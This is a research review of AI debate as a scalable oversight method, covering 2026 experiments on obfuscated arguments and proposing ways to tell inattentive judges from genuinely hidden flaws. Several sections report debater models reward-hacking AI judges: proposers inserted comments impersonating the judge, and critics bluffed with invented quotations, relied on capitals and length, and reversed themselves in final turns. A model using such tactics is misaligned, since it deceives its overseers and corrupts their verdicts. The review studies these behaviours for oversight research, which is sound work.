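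All these cases are known because someone eventually found the flaw. A wrong proof still counts as correct if nobody has found its flaw, so a collection of known errors cannot show how many flaws people are unable to find.

A flaw that went unnoticed for years may also have been less well hidden than the delay suggests. In a debate about an obfuscated argument, the honest side knows that the conclusion is false, so it has a strong reason to keep looking for the flaw. Kempe's readers before Heawood had no such reason, because his theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

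## Models trained to win over AI judges

A small training run for debaters can involve about 50,000 debates, far more than people could judge, so the training experiments of 2026 used AI judges. These judges don't get tired, but they can still skip a check or accept a claim because it is worded confidently.

Most of these experiments use one-sided debates, between a proposer and a critic, about mathematics, programming or logic puzzles. The experimenters know the correct answers, so they can count how often the judge accepts a wrong solution or rejects a correct one. Only an accepted wrong solution can be a case of obfuscation, because a correct solution has no flaw to hide.

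### Training with and without a critic

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The debating model solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

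The researchers compared three sources of reward. The proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution, 74.7% when the judge also saw a critique, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the solution-only judge and the true answers.

This gain is only two percentage points, and it comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. The difference after the peak matters more. As training continued, accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off with one. Developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps working if they train for too long.

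Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's visible reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer answered 128, and the judge agreed, but the correct answer is 704. The proposer had assumed that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon. A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or that the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon.

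When there was a critic, the proposer did not develop these tricks, but it still took shortcuts. In an example from later in training, it had to find the smallest possible product of two sums, and it based its answer on a value that one of the sums could not take. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that at this value a certain cubic equation had only one real solution, while the problem required three. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

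### Critics that hack the judge

The critic needed a word limit because, in preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. In their blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

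Limits of 50 to 150 words made training stable, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject the solution. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. This made no difference, because it earned a reward only when the judge voted against the proposer.

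A smaller project from July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a more serious problem with judge hacking. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on some of the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer of two debate formats, the critic spoke twice and had the last word.

After the first 50 training steps in that format, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, for example by calling it incomplete or not a proper proof. It had also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

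The same thing happened more slowly, and to a lesser extent, when an untrained copy of Qwen was the judge. This judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so its strength seems to have delayed the hacking without preventing it. However, the evidence is limited, because the published results come from a single random seed and the team put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

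The proposer's solutions still became more accurate. This can happen because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still ten times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so the proposer learns to solve problems.

Kenton and colleagues say in their blog post that they mostly do not care whether the critic lies, as long as the proposer improves. The critic's job is to argue its side as hard as it can, whether or not that side is right. Improving the proposer is a sensible goal for training, but here the critic's false claims are themselves wrong arguments that persuade a weaker judge.

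These arguments succeeded because the judge was too weak or too easily impressed, not because they were obfuscated. In the Qwen project, a solution was at most 768 tokens long, or several hundred words, so the judge could read all of it and look for any missing step the critic named. When the critic named none, the judge had no reason to believe the complaint. Such a complaint resembles the objection that worried Barnes and Christiano, that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But that objection is hard to dismiss only when the argument is too long to check, and these solutions were short.

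### Rebuttals, word limits and other rules

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge to see how much its strength mattered, giving it no private reasoning and requiring it to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic now mostly bluffed, by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. The judge could have exposed an invented quotation by looking for it in the solution, so this was again a failure to check.

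Letting the proposer rebut the critic raised accuracy after training with the weakened judge to nearly the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The proposer's rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested rebuttals without training any models. For each of 28 questions, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. Choosing the solutions the judge rated highest imitates the effect of training a proposer, and choosing the most damaging critiques imitates that of training a critic.

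On programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate, while adding a critic made them more accurate. Rebuttals improved accuracy further on programming questions and visual puzzles, but reduced it on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by contrast, rebuttals hardly mattered. In the pairings where debate helped, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. The critics in that study were free to agree with the proposer, whereas those in the other two experiments gained nothing by agreeing. Rebuttals may help mainly when the critic has a reason to bluff and the judge is too weak to notice, though this would not explain the result with Lean.

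The evidence is also mixed on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the most damaging of ten critiques was hardly better than using an ordinary one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, an untrained critic was no better than no critic. One explanation is that choosing the best of a few samples puts much less pressure on the proposer than a long training run. An untrained critic may be good enough until the proposer learns what the critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer starts exploiting the ordinary one.

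Kenton and colleagues tried two other changes that might have been expected to help an inattentive judge. In one, the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. In the other, the proposer wrote in short numbered steps. Both led to worse hacking than the ordinary method without a critic, so making an argument easier to check evidently does not ensure that a judge checks it properly.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a word limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake clearly. In the accuracy figures, this would look the same as if the critic had found nothing. The limit applied only to what the judge could see, and the critic could reason privately at greater length, so the limit was more likely to interfere with explaining a mistake than with finding one.

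### Judges that follow the critic

A judge can reach the right verdict by trusting a critic that happens to be right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, looked at what happened when the critic was wrong. They did not train any models. A strong model solved programming, mathematics or logic problems, another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model from the same family gave a verdict.

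In the first version of the study, debate improved the judges' verdicts for three of five pairs of models. For those pairs, the false positive rate was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, and the judges rejected about as many correct solutions with either method.

The table shows recall, the share of cases the judge classified correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. The last two columns come from a separate review of transcripts about programming problems and show how often judges who gave a correct verdict had visibly checked the solution themselves. Each range covers formats with and without further speeches.

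| Debaters and judge | Recall, critic right | Recall, critic wrong | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Elasky and colleagues' suspicion that the judges mostly rubber-stamped the critic's opinion goes a little too far. When the critic was wrong, the judges still classified about half of the cases correctly, whereas a judge that always copied the critic would have had a recall of 0. Critics also tend to be wrong about harder problems, where recall would probably have been lower anyway.

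The transcript review is better evidence of inattention. Two of the three judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken and summarised what the critic said instead, even though their prompts told them to verify the solution themselves. The third judge nearly always visibly checked the solution, yet its recall was also much lower when the critic was wrong. The review covered only correct verdicts, so it does not show whether, in the cases this judge got wrong, it failed to check or checked badly.

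Most of the critics' mistakes were endorsements of wrong solutions, not false objections to correct ones. If the judge then accepted the wrong solution, it had not ignored a refutation, because the critic had offered none. This was not obfuscation either, because the critic had missed the flaw and judged the solution correct.

A commenter on the post objected that the setup was closer to an elaborate grader than to a debate. The critic gained nothing by misleading the judge, so the study is little evidence of what a critic would do to win. It does show that judges may stop checking even when the critic is honest.

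A judge may also change its verdict too rarely. Kenton and colleagues kept a proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge rarely changed its verdict, or that its verdicts were too erratic for the critic to learn from.

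If so, the judge failed to accept good explanations. But a critic can know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the mistake is, and such a critic would also struggle to convince a judge. The researchers did not examine these transcripts in detail, so their result fits either explanation.

AI judges may also respond to debate differently from people. Carro and colleagues found that human participants became more accurate after a debate. They also ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges and found that weaker models did not correct their judgments in the same way. So when an AI judge gives in to an insistent critic or ignores a good one, that is not strong evidence that a person would do the same.

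### When the critic has no good refutation

Arcadia Alignment's published transcripts include two wrong programs whose critics struggled to show the error. One was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point in a star-shaped network, but the proposer had guessed the formula from a single worked example.

A weak critique tested the formula on a network made up of a centre and two neighbours. It calculated an average of 6 steps, which matched the formula, and found no case where the formula clearly failed. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated an average of 4 steps for the same network and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

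Arcadia Alignment describes this as a successful counterexample, but the correct average is 5 steps. The walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails on this network, but the calculation it gave as proof was wrong. The judge had to answer with a single word and could not work through the calculation first. It reached the right verdict because of a faulty refutation, which would appear in a table of results as a success for debate.

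The other program was meant to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for a production line. It used a search method that can fail when the cost goes up and down several times as the mix changes. Even the strongest critique did not include an input that made the program fail. Of all these experiments, this case came closest to a flaw that an opponent could not find.

Yet the critic had correctly named the search method as the problem. It failed to explain the flaw in a way the judge could check, though a simple example would have proved the point. Suppose a factory has to process ten items a day. A large machine processes ten and costs 100, while a small one processes one and costs 1. Ten small machines would cost 10, but the program's search settles on the large machine.

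The experimenters had turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, which probably made the critics' task harder. They noticed that critics often announced several flaws, retracted them, and only then identified a real one, by which point the judge had good reason to be suspicious. A critic that could reason privately before responding might have started with its best point.

Training can also fail before the debaters produce any arguments worth judging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to prevent obfuscation. One model splits a claim into subclaims, and another estimates how likely each is to be true. Guan and Hou used questions from QuALITY and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Larger models decided whether the final subclaims were true.

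Neither player learned much. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover behaved almost as it had before training. In a sample transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the story.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, not just to scale, though they acknowledge that small models and limited computing power probably contributed. Their evidence does not establish this mismatch, because a model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts cannot play the game properly, whatever its incentives are. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to use with weak models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the protocol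 prevents obfuscation.

### Why these experiments could hardly detect obfuscation

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. In most of these experiments, however, the proposer chose its own answer and usually had no reason to know when that answer was wrong. The critic was often a copy of the same model and could easily make the same mistake.

In one test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to solve the problem privately, add a subtle error that changed the answer, and present the result convincingly. A proposer that follows these instructions knows where the error is, so its argument is deceptive without being obfuscated. Training also taught the model to ignore the instructions, and it ended up solving problems about as well as a model that had never received them.

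The arguments were also too small. Solutions to contest problems are usually short enough for a critic to read in full, and the critic can often solve the problem itself. It can then refute a wrong answer without finding the proposer's mistake, much as a single quotation could settle a debate about a short story. No proposer in the mathematics and programming experiments had to divide a large argument into a tree and defend one branch of it. Guan and Hou used trees but kept them shallow to save computing power, and they say this ruled out many of the situations in which obfuscation arises.

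Finding the flaw mattered even less in Kenton and colleagues' experiment because the judge was instructed to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A critic could point out a real mistake and still leave the judge unsure, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. The researchers note that the judge might then have to solve the whole problem itself. A judge can do that with a contest problem, but not with the enormous arguments debate was invented to handle.

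None of the five studies systematically recorded whether the critic had found the actual flaw. They measured how often proposers and judges were correct, and some also described typical transcripts. The accuracy figures do not show which step of the refutation failed when a judge accepted a wrong solution, though reading the critic's private reasoning might sometimes reveal it. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they had no measure of obfuscation, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* states that the problem does not directly apply to its form of debate.

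Still, if obfuscation had been widespread, Kenton and colleagues' judge would probably have accepted a growing share of wrong solutions as proposers learned to hide mistakes from critics. Instead, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer than it did without a critic. In contest mathematics, proposers seem to have found it easier to win by solving the problem than by hiding an error from an opponent who could read the whole solution.

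## Experiments that could tell the two apart

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *FindTheFlaws* (2025) that AI oversight researchers usually check whether judges reject wrong solutions, but seldom whether they do so for the right reason. If judges' accuracy falls on harder questions, they may be struggling to follow honest arguments, or the debaters on both sides may be relying on more dubious ones.

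Five kinds of experiment could show whether judges are overlooking flaws that opponents can find, or whether the arguments are obfuscated, so that opponents can't find the flaws. In each experiment, the researchers know where the flaw is, even if the participants don't. The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

| Experiment | If judges overlook findable flaws | If the arguments are obfuscated | Main confound |
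|---|---|---|---|
| Give judges of the same transcripts more time, expertise or help | They accept fewer wrong arguments | They accept almost as many | Judges may find the flaw themselves |
| Show judges the flaw | Verdicts change when researchers highlight a point the debater had already made | Verdicts change when judges see the flaw for the first time | Judges may defer to the researchers |
| Ask equally able opponents to find the flaw | They do much better than chance, even with long arguments | They stay close to chance as arguments lengthen | Opponents may search badly |
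| Match wrong arguments with correct ones | Careful judges can tell them apart | Even careful judges cannot | Clues unrelated to the flaw |
| Compare arguers who know where the flaw is with arguers who don't | Opponents find both kinds of flaw, but judges accept both kinds of argument | Opponents find fewer flaws when the arguer doesn't know either | The two groups write different arguments |

Both problems may occur in the same set of debates, so real results will probably fall somewhere between the two columns.

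### More time, expertise or help for the judge

Suppose researchers collect debates that the wrong side won and show the unchanged transcripts to new judges. Some get five minutes and others thirty. The researchers could also give some judges an AI assistant, or teach half of them the relevant physics beforehand. (Comparing laypeople with physicists would be easier, but the two groups differ in more than their knowledge of physics.)

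One experiment is to give the same transcript to new judges with more time. If Bob showed that 91 is 7 times 13 and the first judge missed it, the new judges should side with him more often. If Bob could only guess where Alice's error was, the extra time should not help, because nothing in the transcript shows where it was.

However, judges with more time can also look for the flaw themselves. Suppose an argument has 64 steps, one of them is wrong, and checking a step takes two minutes. A judge who checks steps at random has a 6% chance of finding the flaw in eight minutes and a 12.5% chance in sixteen, and can check every step in a little over two hours. Extra time therefore helps slightly even if the argument is obfuscated for opponents with similar time limits. Researchers can allow for this by sorting the transcripts beforehand according to whether the honest debater explained the flaw.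 If haste is the problem, extra time should help mainly with transcripts that contain an explanation.

Even without extra time, the new judges would probably do better than the original ones, because the researchers picked debates that someone had judged wrongly, and some of those verdicts were bad luck. The experiment should therefore compare judges who get more time with other new judges who work under the original conditions. The set should also include correct arguments, because judges with more time may just become more suspicious of everything.

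Liu and colleagues ran a related controlled experiment that varied the wording of the debate and kept the judging conditions the same. They generated debates about four detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals and left the other side's unchanged. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and had to spend a minimum time on each turn. The researchers also excluded people who read faster than 400 words a minute. An experiment on haste would have to relax these rules for some judges.

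The experiment would also have to balance the speaking order. In Liu and colleagues' debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, but 41% of the time when it spoke second. A difference that large could easily hide a modest effect of time.

### Showing judges the flaw

A more direct test is to ask judges for a verdict, reveal the flawed step with an explanation, and ask again. Carro and colleagues similarly questioned people before and after whole debates, each time asking how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Such ratings could identify judges who become less confident after a refutation but don't change sides.

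The judge must be able to check the explanation. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers a usable rule. A critique must come with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and is valid only if a verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. A separate category covers complaints that an answer is too obscure to check within the budget, and even these must identify specific gaps. Under this rule, "91 is 7 times 13" would be valid, but Bob's certainty that there is an error somewhere among 41 billion primes would not fit either category.

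Interpreting the result requires checking whether the honest debater explained the flaw in the original transcript. If the debater never explained it, and most judges change their verdicts once they see it, the debate failed because the judges weren't given the explanation they needed. Obfuscation would produce this result, but so would a weak honest debater. If the debater did explain the flaw, and judges change their verdicts only when researchers highlight the explanation, the judges probably overlooked it the first time. Judges who still don't change their verdicts may lack the expertise to follow the explanation, or may be attached to their first opinion.

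Judges may also change their verdicts because they assume researchers would only point out a real error. To measure this, researchers can show other judges an invented flaw in a correct argument. If 70% of judges abandon a wrong argument after seeing its real flaw, and 50% abandon a correct argument after seeing an invented one, most of the change is deference. Asking judges to explain the flaw in their own words would also help. For AI judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a questionnaire that recorded whether the judge worked out its own derivation and whether it cited what the debaters said.

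### Searching for the flaw

Experiments on judges do not show whether an equally able opponent could have found the flaw. To test that, researchers can give the argument to new opponents, tell them its conclusion is false, and let each examine a fixed number of steps. The opponents should be people or models who could have written the argument themselves, and examining those steps should take about as much effort as writing the argument took.

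Suppose each argument has 64 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. An opponent reads the argument and picks eight steps to check, one at a time. A referee who knows the answer says whether each chosen step is sound. An opponent who picks at random will find the flaw in 12.5% of the arguments (8/64). If the rules also let opponents guess one more step at the end, that rate rises to 14.1% (9/64), so the researchers have to decide in advance whether to allow the guess.

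They also have to decide how many arguments to use. Suppose they want to be able to tell 12.5% from 25%, which would mean that opponents do twice as well as chance. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The usual approximation gives:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.125 × 0.875) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75)) / (0.25 − 0.125)]² ≈ 66

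The opponents would find about eight of the 66 flaws at chance, and 16 or 17 at a 25% success rate. The calculation assumes 66 different arguments. If eleven people searched the same six arguments, there would still be 66 results, but one argument with an obvious flaw could account for a sixth of them.

Scoring is harder if opponents describe the flaw in their own words, because a vague remark should not count and the argument may contain a second flaw that researchers overlooked. With two flaws among 64 steps, eight random picks find at least one 23.6% of the time, so an opponent guessing at random would seem to do almost twice as well as chance. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests AI judges on machine learning research designs with planted flaws, counts a critique as finding the planted flaw only if it names the same altered part of the design, the same direction of change and the same reason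 the change does harm. Critiques that identify another plausible flaw go into a separate category.

### What 13% and 60% would mean

If opponents found 13% of the flaws, they would have done about as well as chance. This would be consistent with obfuscation but wouldn't establish it, because with 66 arguments the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 23%, so the opponents might still be usefully better than chance at finding flaws. Distinguishing a true rate of 15% from chance would take about 1,440 arguments.

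Without a referee, opponents who search well could still score only 13%. Suppose they reach the flawed step in 25% of the arguments but recognise the flaw in only half of those. They would score 12.5%, despite reaching the flawed step twice as often as someone who picks steps at random.

If opponents found 60% of the flaws, they would clearly know where to look, and most of the arguments would not be obfuscated for opponents of this ability. If arguments whose flaws they found had won debates, researchers would have to look for the cause in the original opponent's search or explanation, or in the judge.

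But 60% is an average. Opponents might always find the flaw in some arguments and do no better than chance (12.5%) on the rest. The second group would then make up about 46% of the arguments (0.54 × 100% + 0.46 × 12.5% ≈ 60%), so almost half might still be obfuscated. To find out, researchers could give each argument to three opponents who work separately. All three would miss the flaw in about 6% of the arguments if every argument is equally hard (0.4³), but in about 31% if there are two groups (0.46 × 0.875³).

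Longer arguments provide another check. With eight picks, the chance of finding the flaw by guessing falls to 3.1% for 256 steps and 0.8% for 1,024. An opponent who can usually tell which half of an argument contains the flaw is much less affected, because doubling the length adds only one more halving. If the opponent is right 90% of the time at each halving, the chance of reaching the flawed step falls only from 53% to 35% as the argument grows from 64 steps to 1,024. However, long arguments tire people, which could make a findable flaw look obfuscated. Spreading the search over several sessions would reduce this problem.

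### Matching wrong arguments with correct ones

An argument whose flaw no opponent can find still does not meet Barnes and Christiano's original definition of an obfuscated argument if the honest debater can convince the judge that someone should have found the flaw by now. To test this, researchers need correct arguments that look like the flawed ones. The iceberg puzzle provides a simple pair. "The water level stays the same" is true if the iceberg contains an air bubble and false if it contains a railway spike. The arguments for the claim in the two cases could have the same number of steps, arranged in the same way. Each judge would see one of the two arguments and an opponent who insists that it contains a flaw, honestly in one case and dishonestly in the other.

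The useful measure is the gap between how often judges accept correct arguments and how often they accept wrong ones. Judges who accept 70% of both cannot tell them apart, while judges who accept 95% of the correct arguments and 70% of the wrong ones are too lenient but can see a difference. If the judges were careless, the gap should widen when they take more care, whereas if the arguments are obfuscated, it should stay small however carefully they read.

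*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) separates leniency from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by testing 14 AI judges on both, with and without explanations. Plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate for incorrect answers by 12 to 14 percentage points on average, and explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain ones.

The study also used vacuous explanations, which had the same format but did not support the answer. With these, judges accepted 10% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect without an explanation, compared with 36% to 39% with plausible explanations. Most of the effect therefore came from the content of the explanations rather than the extra text. A debate experiment could include a similar control, such as a reply of normal length that makes no specific objection.

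Judges might tell matched arguments apart by something other than the flaw, such as a conclusion that sounds odd. Researchers can test this by showing some judges only the conclusions. They could also let judges practise on some pairs, with feedback, and then test them on pairs from another subject. If the judges could still spot the wrong arguments, they would have found a distinguishing feature that Barnes and Christiano could not see.

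### Arguers who know where the flaw is

Researchers can ask one group of arguers to plant an error in correct arguments, and another to follow Barnes and Christiano's method for building arguments whose flaw the arguer can't locate. A specialist then works out which of the second group's subclaims are false. To check that the second group doesn't know where its flaws are, researchers can pay its members for naming their own flawed step and see whether they do better than chance.

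If an arguer's ignorance of a flaw makes it harder for others to find, opponents should find planted errors more often than errors the arguer made unknowingly. If the problem is inattentive judges, opponents should find both kinds of error, but judges should still accept the arguments that contain them.

The two groups write different arguments, and a planted error may stand out simply because it does not fit the correct text around it. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the same finished arguments to new defenders and telling only half of them where the flaw is. Any difference in results between the two halves must then come from the defence. An informed defender may steer the debate away from the flaw or reveal it under cross-examination, but cross-examining an uninformed defender should not help the opponent find the flaw, because that defender does not know where it is.

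### Knowing that a conclusion is false, but not why

The hardest condition to establish is that the opponent knows the conclusion is false but doesn't know why. Researchers can tell the opponent the right answer, but then the opponent is relying on someone else's word rather than their own experience.

A better experiment would ask opponents to judge many conclusions before they read any arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did something similar by measuring how accurately critics classified solutions as right or wrong, separately from the judges' performance. If an opponent were right about 95% of the conclusions but found the flaws no more often than chance, the arguments would fit the definition of obfuscated arguments well.

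The probabilities given by Bob, the opponent, are also informative. If an obfuscated argument has 64 steps, he should give each step about a one in 64 chance of being the false one, but be almost certain that one of them is false. If he instead doubted each step independently by that amount, he would see only a 64% chance that the argument contains a flaw (1 − (63/64)^64). Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem with their scoring and solved it with conditional probabilities, which let Bob say that claim A is 50% likely to be true and that claim B has no chance of being true if A is true.

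Opponents may also have a reason that doesn't show where the argument goes wrong but is still a good reason to reject its conclusion, as Barnes did in the debate about the pipes. If judges find such a reason convincing, the wrong argument can lose without anyone finding its flaw. Researchers should therefore ask opponents to write down all their reasons, and test those on judges too.

### Ruling out a poor search

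Opponents may miss a flaw because they are bored, tired or using a bad method. Researchers can pay them for finding flaws and mix in arguments whose flaws comparable people have already found. If the opponents miss those flaws too, their failure on the other arguments is only weak evidence that the flaws there are hard to find.

Experimenters can also vary the budget. Someone who picks steps at random will find the flaw in 25% of the arguments with 16 picks and in 50% with 32. If doubling the budget raised success from 13% to 80%, the arguments would be obfuscated only in the weak sense that a little more effort is enough to find the flaw.

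Failed searches cannot prove that no equally able opponent would find the error, because a better method may still expose it, as one did in the draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture.

It would therefore help to include some arguments whose flaw opponents can find only by guessing. Researchers could secretly choose two very large primes and multiply them. They could then divide the numbers from 2 up to the square root of the product into 64 ranges, so that the smaller prime is equally likely to be in any of them. Alice claims that none of the ranges contains a prime factor. A primality test shows everyone that she must be wrong about one range, but only the researchers know which. If opponents did much better than 12.5%, they would have to be picking up an unintended clue. Judges could learn to distrust such arguments, as with RSA-2048, but the arguments would still show how opponents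 search when they have no clues.

### Datasets with known errors

Existing datasets can supply some of the findable flaws. The FindTheFlaws collection by Recchia and colleagues has five parts:

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, mainly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 altered correct solutions, and the researchers reviewed the changes |
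| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own answers, which clinicians assessed |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for opposite answers, and experts marked each sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, about half with faulty solutions | GPT-4 inserted bugs into correct programs |

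GPQA Diamond Plus is probably the most useful dataset for debate. The experts tried to make the flawed solutions convincing to non-experts who had time to search the internet, and they marked the step containing the first error. Researchers could measure how often opponents find that step, then show the step to judges who had accepted the solution.

None of the five datasets consists of obfuscated arguments. Whoever plants an error knows where it is, and unplanned errors can be too common. In CELS, the reviewers agreed that 39% of the sentences were flawed, and the average argument was about eleven sentences long. An opponent could find a flaw in many of these arguments by picking sentences at random. The errors also come from old models, so current models may find many of them easily.

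Expert labels are not always reliable either. Reviewers disagreed about 18% of the CELS sentences. Clinicians typically spent 29 minutes on each medical question, but none agreed with the official answers more than 59% of the time. Four of the altered TheoremQA solutions contain an error but still reach the correct final answer.

Python650 shows why researchers should record reasons as well as verdicts. GPT-4 wrote an argument for and against each program, and programmers checked both. Of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, 323 had problems. When a debater wins with such an argument, the judge decides correctly, but the debater has not found the flaw.

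Formally checked proofs avoid most disagreements of this kind. Once Lean, a computer proof checker, has verified every step of a proof, researchers can use the proof as a correct argument of known length. To make a matching wrong argument, they could derive a false conclusion from one false lemma, hide that lemma among true ones, and have Lean check all the other steps. Damaging a proof of a true theorem would leave the theorem true. If a program chose the false lemma, neither debater would need to know which one it was.

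The opponents could not use Lean during the experiment, because it would show immediately that one lemma had no valid proof. They would have to read the argument in ordinary language, and translating it might introduce new errors or make the false lemma stand out.

### What the AI Security Institute asked for

In August 2025, UK AISI invited researchers to fill two of these gaps. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, it asks for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with obfuscated arguments. In its cognitive science research agenda, it asks for a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants, and notes that nobody had yet tested the protocol empirically. It also asks there whether cross-examination helps human debaters and how much small changes in the inputs affect a debate's outcome.

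Neither the dataset nor a human trial of prover-estimator debate had come to light by early December 2026. Guan and Hou tested the protocol, but with small AI models and no human participants. They recommend getting training to work on easier tasks before testing for obfuscation on benchmarks with deep trees, hidden flaws and branches that differ greatly in how hard they are to check. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still listed the protocol among theoretical proposals.

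The institute has since funded a large programme of alignment research. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, after more than 800 applications. None of the three projects it describes is a trial of prover-estimator debate or a dataset of obfuscated arguments, though one of the other 57 could be. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

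The dataset of obfuscated arguments should probably come first. Without it, a human trial of prover-estimator debate could show whether people can follow the rules, but not whether the rules stop obfuscated arguments from winning.

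## Whether stronger models will obfuscate more

Without a dataset of known obfuscated arguments, nobody can measure whether they become more common as models improve, so forecasts have to rely on theory and on experiments that were mostly designed to test something else. The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still suggests that debaters will drift towards obfuscation in some settings. Barnes is less certain. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes lists several reasons why obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, but does not think the paper's protocol solves the problem.

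### Why obfuscation might become more common

The argument for expecting more obfuscation combines claims from several researchers:

- Training rewards whatever wins, so debaters will learn to obfuscate if it wins.
- Obfuscation takes a skill that most people lack but stronger models may have.
- An opponent that improves equally will fall behind if searching for a flaw becomes harder faster than hiding one does.
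- Once judges stop falling for surface tricks, obfuscation is what a dishonest debater has left.

The claim about training is well supported. In every setup that Kenton and colleagues tried, a model trained on a judge's verdicts without an opponent learned to exploit the judge. But obfuscation will spread in the same way only if it wins more often than honesty does. Suppose an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer wins 80% of debates. Training won't push a model toward that argument if the model can identify the right answer and win 90% of debates by defending it. It will if the honest argument is long and fragile and wins only 60%. When debaters can choose their answers, training should therefore produce obfuscation mainly on questions whose right answers are hard to defend.

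People's limited skill at obfuscation is weak evidence about what models could do, since a model can keep track of far more subclaims. However, Barnes now considers it "definitely plausible" that the original method for constructing obfuscated arguments fails for many false claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how a debater's knowledge is structured. Greater knowledge could also make obfuscation harder. A stronger model can write subtler subclaims, but an equally strong opponent will have informed opinions about more of them.

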